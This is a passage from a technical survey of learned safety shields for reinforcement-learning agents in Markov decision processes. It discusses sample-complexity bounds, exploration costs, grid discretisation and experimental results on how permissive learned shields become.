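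A designer can restore the guarantee by limiting the look-ahead, or by supplying the graph or p_min. Another option is to supply a time scale, as Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, do. Their recurrence time T is the time within which a run will almost certainly have settled into a set of states that it never leaves, and have visited each of those states twice. From then on, the finite run reveals how the infinite one would continue. The visits they require per pair grow as

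|S|² · T² / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors, where |S| is the number of states and ε sets the accuracy. This has the same form as h²/g², with the recurrence time in place of the look-ahead.

The grid example from Perez and colleagues has 12 states, four actions and a recurrence time of 19. With ε = 0.05 and an overall error chance of 0.1, their formula requires about 71 million visits per pair and guarantees a success probability within 30 percentage points of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and every run they observed ended with an optimal policy, so they concluded that the threshold may be needlessly large in practice. A designer who knows only p_min can use it to bound T, but that bound is exponential in the number of states, like the one on the hitting time.

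### How long it takes to collect the visits

Because an agent, unlike a simulator, has to travel to each pair, the layout of the environment can matter far more than the statistics.

We can compare two corridors, each five steps long, with four actions in every state. The limit is zero and the threshold is 44 visits. The agent chooses a random action in 5 percent of its decisions, so it takes any particular uncertified action with probability 0.05/4 = 0.0125.

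In the first corridor, the agent can retreat from every state, and the seed includes these retreats. After 44 tries of the first step forward, the learner has identified where the step leads and has a safe action there, so it certifies the step. The agent can then walk to the new edge of the certified set and try the next step. Each of the five steps takes about 44/0.0125 = 3,520 arrivals at the edge, so all five take about 17,600.

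The second corridor has no retreats, and only its far end is safe to stay in. The learner can't certify the first step until it knows all five, because until then it has no evidence that an agent in the corridor can avoid Bad. Suppose the shield ends the episode whenever the agent is in a state without a certified action and doesn't happen to make a random move. The agent then has to make five correct random moves in a row, with probability

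0.0125⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 3 times in 10 billion attempts. Collecting 44 visits to the last step takes about 144 billion attempts. More generally, if x is the probability of one correct random move, a corridor of k steps takes about k · m/x arrivals when the learner can certify one step at a time, and m/x^k when it has to certify them all together.

A fallback rule that allows every action in uncertified states would help a lot, because only the first step would then need a random move. If the agent picked evenly among the four actions after that, it would reach and take the last step about once in 20,000 attempts. Along the way, it would also try the corridor's other actions, including any that lead to Bad.

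The exponential growth comes from moving at random, not from the learning problem. Like R-max, the algorithm of Perez and colleagues seeks out unknown pairs. Their bound on the number of steps before the agent's policy is reliably near-optimal grows as |S|³ · |A| · T³/ε⁴, where |A| is the number of actions. This is large but polynomial in |S|, |A|, T and 1/ε. In the second corridor, an agent that sought out the least-tried action could reach the far end within a few thousand steps, provided that a mistake only causes a reset.

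The algorithm in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explores without any reward and collects data that are good enough for every later reward that totals at most 1. It needs on the order of

|S| · |A| · (|S| + log(1/δ)) / ε²

episodes, apart from logarithmic factors, and the episode length enters only through those factors. For 100 states, 4 actions, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is about 16 million episodes. The saving comes partly from neglecting states that the agent can hardly ever reach, because they barely affect the reward. A shield that must agree with the true one on all reachable states can't neglect them. If the agent can reach a state in at most one episode in a million, 44 visits to a pair there take at least 44 million episodes on average, however well it plans.

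### Continuous states

Positions and speeds are continuous, so an agent may never visit exactly the same state twice. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) divides the state space into cells and computes the shield on an interval model with one state per cell. Each interval must account for both the learning error and every point in the cell. More data reduces the learning error but not the cell size.

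Suppose a vehicle either moves exactly 1 metre per step or stays still, and everything from the 10-metre mark onwards is forbidden. The true shield lets the vehicle move whenever it is short of 9 metres. If the learned shield uses cells 0.4 metres wide, one cell runs from 8.8 to 9.2 metres. The learned shield has to block the move throughout that cell, because a vehicle at 9.1 metres would cross the mark. It therefore also stops a vehicle at 8.9 metres that could move safely, even if it knows the dynamics perfectly. With cells a tenth as wide, the wrongly blocked strip is at most 4 centimetres.

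The learned shield therefore converges to the true one only if the data grow and the grid cells shrink. With a fixed grid, more data bring the learned shield closer to the best shield for that grid. The cells must shrink slowly enough that the learning error in each one still falls. A learner that counts visits cell by cell needs much more data to achieve this. In a system with six state variables, like the spacecraft in Reed and Lahijanian's experiments, halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 64. Halving the statistical error in each cell takes four times as many visits, so halving both the cell width and this error takes 256 times the data.

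Reed and Lahijanian combine a neural network with a Gaussian process instead of counting by cell, so measurements in one cell also inform predictions in others. This requires them to assume a known bound on how irregular the dynamics can be. They also assume that the random disturbances have a maximum size. Otherwise, some disturbance would eventually push the system out of any bounded region, and no shield could keep it safe forever.

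## Do learned shields become permissive in experiments?

Learned shields loosen as data accumulate. When every state-action pair gets enough samples, agents using learned shields earn nearly as much reward as agents using the true shield. The results are more mixed when the shield also controls which data the agent collects. Most of this evidence comes from rewards, because researchers rarely reported which state-action pairs their shields allowed.

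### When a simulator supplies every visit

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled every pair equally often from a simulator before the agent began to learn. No shield could get in the way of the data, so their experiments test only how fast the statistical error shrinks. They used three environments, each in two variants:

| Environment | States that matter for safety | Safety rule | Required chance of obeying it |
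|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 1,040 | Don't use the fast mode too often | 50% |
| Media streaming, variant | 2,222 | Keep a randomly changing danger level low | 50% |
| Gridworld with bombs | 225 | Never step on a bomb | 50% |
| Gridworld, variant | 4,950 | After stepping on a bomb, get to a medic within ten steps | 99% |
| Pacman | 4,624 | Avoid the ghost | 95% |
| Slippery Pacman | 4,624 | Avoid the ghost although moves can go wrong | 50% |

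The experiments in each environment compared the true budget shield with three learned ones. One used plain frequencies, and the other two used intervals, one with the graph known and one with it unknown. As the sample size grew from 10 to 20,000 per pair, the agents using the interval shields earned increasing reward, ending close to that of the agent using the true shield.

The shield built from frequencies often missed the required safety level when samples were few. With 10 samples, an action that fails 10 percent of the time shows no failures in 35 percent of cases, and this shield then treats it as harmless.

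The interval shields had the opposite problem in slippery Pacman. With few samples, the lowest provable risk was above 50 percent and no shield existed.

When the graph was unknown, the learner also needed a minimum number of samples per state-action pair to rule out unseen next states. Beyond that minimum, Hoeffding's formula implies that not knowing the graph of the basic gridworld requires only about 31 percent more samples for intervals of the same width. With 225 states and five actions, the learner has to divide its allowed chance of error among 225 × 225 × 5 = 253,125 conceivable transitions, compared with 5,625 if the graph were known and each pair had five possible next states. The larger burden is the sampling that both cases require, since 20,000 samples for each of the gridworld's 1,125 pairs makes 22.5 million.

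The safety results are less precise than the reward results. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used three random seeds and 15 episodes per evaluation. A policy that breaks its rule in 5 percent of episodes has a 46 percent chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation, so one such evaluation can't confirm that a policy meets a 99 percent requirement. Averaging over seeds and over training makes the estimates somewhat more precise.

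Their program is also less permissive than the shield in their theorem. In the theorem, the agent decides how to divide its risk budget among the possible next states, but the program uses a fixed rule that sets every next state's budget the same amount above its minimum. In the fork with two rooms and a limit of 50 percent, this rule would give each room a budget of 50 percent, so the agent could be reckless at most half the time in either room. If only recklessness on the right earned a reward, the agent would get half of what the best safe policy earns. More data wouldn't change this, and comparing rewards wouldn't reveal it if both shields divided the budget the same way.

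### When the dataset is fixed

Galesloot and colleagues gave their learner the graph and a fixed set of runs, but no simulator to query. A partly random baseline policy had collected the runs without a shield. They tested the learner on randomly generated environments, a boat near a waterfall, a slippery frozen lake and a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

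The shield helped most when data were scarce. In Pacman, at every dataset size, the worst 1 percent of runs with a shield did better on average than all runs without one. On the frozen lake, small datasets led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With large datasets, shielded and unshielded learners performed about equally well, so in these tasks the shield no longer blocked anything the learner needed for a good reward.

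The baseline policy's reward is also a more direct sign that the shields loosened. In some benchmarks, the policy earned less with a shield built from a large dataset than with one built from a small dataset. Galesloot and colleagues explain that the intervals narrowed while the risk limit stayed the same, so the shield allowed more actions. The baseline doesn't optimise anything, so it took some of the newly allowed actions even when they lowered its reward.

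Here a more permissive shield coincided with a lower reward. Allowing more actions can't reduce the best reward achievable under a shield, but it can reduce the reward a particular policy earns.

### Shields inferred from the agent's own runs

An online learner has to collect its data while its own shield restricts its actions. Two early online experiments from 2022 started without a graph and used automata learning, which infers a model by merging histories that seem to have the same possible futures. Both treated unseen actions optimistically during training.

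Tappler and colleagues proposed switching to the pessimistic assumption for the permanent shield after training. Waga and colleagues added an extra state labelled as safe to the model and made every unseen action lead to it, so their shield never blocks an action merely for lack of data.

Tappler and colleagues used 24 slippery gridworlds, in three layouts and eight sizes, with 30 repetitions of 30,000 episodes each. Their learner described a tile only by its terrain and the pits next to it, so experience on one tile also counted for similar tiles elsewhere. The results depended on the layout:

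- In the zigzag worlds, where the direct route passes close to pits, the shield made no difference in the three smallest sizes. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded ones took about twice as long.
- In the worlds with slippery shortcuts, the shield made almost no difference at any size.
- In the largest world with walls, shielded agents reached the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes. Unshielded agents still didn't do so after 30,000.

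These shields evidently allowed enough actions for the task. But the plots show only rewards and violations, so we can't tell from them how many safe actions the stricter final shield would remove. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to experience some violations before the shield can prevent others.

Waga and colleagues ran seven benchmarks 30 times each, comparing their shield with no shield and with safe padding, an earlier method that keeps the agent away from states close to danger. Their shield led to the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour in all seven. Compared with no shield, the number of these episodes fell by about 77 percent in a car-racing game, but by only 20 percent, from 6,996 to 5,623, in a small grid with a second, randomly moving robot.

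In that grid, the final controllers were also worse than those trained without a shield. They were safe in 73 percent of test episodes, compared with 80 percent, and earned an average reward of 0.07, compared with 0.37. On a simulated sidewalk, the reward was 0.67, compared with 0.93. Waga and colleagues suspect that the learner generalised too far and blocked useful actions because they resembled harmful ones.

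An optimistic shield that only records transitions never removes a safe pair, but one that also merges situations can. If the learner wrongly merges a safe situation with a dangerous one, the shield blocks the safe action, and the agent may never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Waga and colleagues note that the learner may not get the data it needs for a correct model even in the limit, because the shield interferes with exploration. They argue that the shield still becomes safe if the agent keeps trying every action the shield allows and the episodes are long enough, but they don't argue that wrongly blocked actions become available again. To make wrong merges less likely, their learner merges two situations only if a long enough sequence of shared experience supports it.

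### Learning behind a pessimistic shield

Brorholt and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of the full online loop. Their learner knew the graph but not the probabilities. By default it used a pessimistic shield with LUI intervals, a risk limit of 5 percent and a look-ahead of 100 steps. It also used the fallback rule, the updates every 1,000 episodes and the 5 percent of random moves outside the shield, all described earlier.

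They tested 21 configurations in five environments, with 100 runs of each. The comparisons included an agent without a shield and an agent behind a shield built in the same way from the true probabilities. A program calculated the exact risk of every final policy, so the safety figures don't depend on a small number of test episodes. The default configuration gave these averages:

| Environment | States | Task | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
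|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Keep clear of another plane | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | Get past a predator without slipping towards it | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Reach one of several goals without falling into a hole | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | Choose between a safe road and a risky, more rewarding one | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing | 8.27 | 3.9% |

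In most environments, the learned shield led to about as many violations during training as the true one. The largest reported gap in reward between the two was in the gravity environment. With the true shield, the agent earned 19.86 and 4.5 percent of episodes were unsafe. With the learned shield, it earned less than half as much, at a slightly lower risk. Without a shield, it earned 30.35 and crashed in 99.2 percent of episodes.

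Blocked actions may not explain all of that gap. The agent behind the learned shield also has to adapt after every shield update, whereas the true shield never changes. In the gravity environment and two others, reward dropped temporarily after updates. Freezing the final learned shield and computing the best policy behind it could separate the two causes, but Brorholt and colleagues don't report such a test.

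In the aircraft environment, the agent using the learned shield earned slightly more reward than the agent using the true shield because it took more risk. Comparing reward alone would therefore make the learned shield look better. The other plane moves at random, so learning its behaviour takes more data, and the learned shield relied on its fallback rule most of the time.

#### Narrow paths

Brorholt and colleagues warn that more episodes don't necessarily bring the loop to the best possible shield. For example, a map of the states visited during one antlion run of 10,000 episodes shows that the agent found the goal behind the interval shields but kept to a few narrow paths. It moved more freely behind the true shield or without one. Behind a shield built from smoothed point estimates, it hardly left the area around the start.

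The probability estimates followed the same pattern. Brorholt and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the true probabilities and the shield's estimates, averaged over all pairs. Most of the improvement came at the first update. After that, the estimates kept improving for the pairs the agent used often, but this barely affected the average.

When random moves also had to obey the shield, the agent stopped exploring. It earned less reward in the antlion and gravity environments because it missed better routes that it found when random moves could bypass the shield. The restriction had no significant effect on reward in some of the other environments, where the first route the agent found was already good enough.

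The gap in the gravity environment may be temporary, because random moves can bypass the shield. But later checkpoints are riskier, and if exploring them takes several unlikely moves in a row, closing the gap could take a very long time.

#### Updating less often

Recomputing the shield more often didn't reliably improve it. The table shows the average reward for different intervals between updates, with the share of unsafe episodes in brackets.

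| Episodes between updates | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 (9.7%) | 78.71 (5.4%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
| 500 | −10.46 (11.0%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | 2.95 (1.9%) |
| 1,000 | 5.27 (4.5%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
| 1,500 | 6.17 (3.7%) | 54.40 (3.6%) | 11.02 (3.5%) |
| 2,000 | 6.06 (4.0%) | 57.93 (3.6%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

In the antlion environment, frequent updates led to less reward and more danger, probably because an early update ends the initial phase, when the fallback rule allows many actions, before the agent has tried enough of them. In the gravity environment, waiting 2,000 episodes instead of 1,000 raised the reward by more than half but doubled the share of unsafe episodes. In the sinkhole environment, by contrast, frequent updates gave the best rewards. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single update interval is best in every environment.

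The look-ahead mattered even more in the gravity environment. With 6 steps, the agent earned 24.61, and 47.1 percent of episodes were unsafe. With 200 steps, it earned 1.24, and 1.5 percent were unsafe. A longer look-ahead makes the true shield stricter too, and it gives model errors more steps to build up. Brorholt and colleagues computed the true shield only for 100 steps, so their results can't separate these effects.

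### How should permissiveness be measured?

If L is the set of pairs the learned shield allows and T the set the true shield allows, two numbers describe the difference:

share of safe pairs allowed = |L ∩ T| / |T|

pairs wrongly allowed = |L \ T|

Both numbers can cover all pairs or only those a safe agent can reach. The two shields are equal when the share is 100 percent and no pair is wrongly allowed. In a simulation the researchers know the true probabilities, so they could compute both numbers after every update with little extra computation. None of the studies above reports them, and it isn't clear that anyone has published such a count for a shield learned online.

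*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* comes closest to measuring permissiveness, by reporting the share of an agent's proposed choices that a shield allows. However, its shields start from a known model, and the share depends on the agent as well as the shield. In the drone-delivery task, the same classical shield allowed 21 percent of the choices of an agent trained only for reward, 55 percent for an agent trained to be cautious, and 72 percent for one that acted at random.

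The other measures can fail to detect a blocked door. Suppose three learners in the toy example have a limit of zero and are not given the graph. Each has exact probabilities for the pairs in its data and assumes that every other pair leads to Bad. The reward is in Corridor.

| Pairs without data | Average total variation distance | Share of the best reward | Safe pairs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
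| Jump | 0.15 | 100% | 5 of 5 |
| North | 0.17 | 100% | 4 of 5 |
| North, wait in Room | 0.33 | 100% | 3 of 5 |

All three agents earn the maximum. The models in the top two rows have almost the same error, but one shield equals the true shield and the other never lets the agent into Room. If the designer later moved the reward to Room, the agents in the bottom two rows would earn nothing.

How often a shield uses its fallback rule isn't a good measure of permissiveness either. In all of Brorholt and colleagues' environments except the aircraft, most shields rarely used the rule after one or two updates. But a shield that allows exactly one action in every state the agent visits would also never use it.

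Counting pairs has weaknesses too. It gives the same weight to the only door into a large area as to a pointless way of standing still. It also doesn't work for budget shields, where one would have to compare the budgets themselves. Measuring rewards on several tasks the agent didn't train for would help show whether the missing pairs matter.

It would also help to report how many visits each safe pair that the shield still blocks has had. If a pair has thousands of visits, the intervals are too wide or the risk is too close to the limit. If it has no visits after a long run, the agent isn't reaching it, and better statistics for the pairs the agent already visits may not help.
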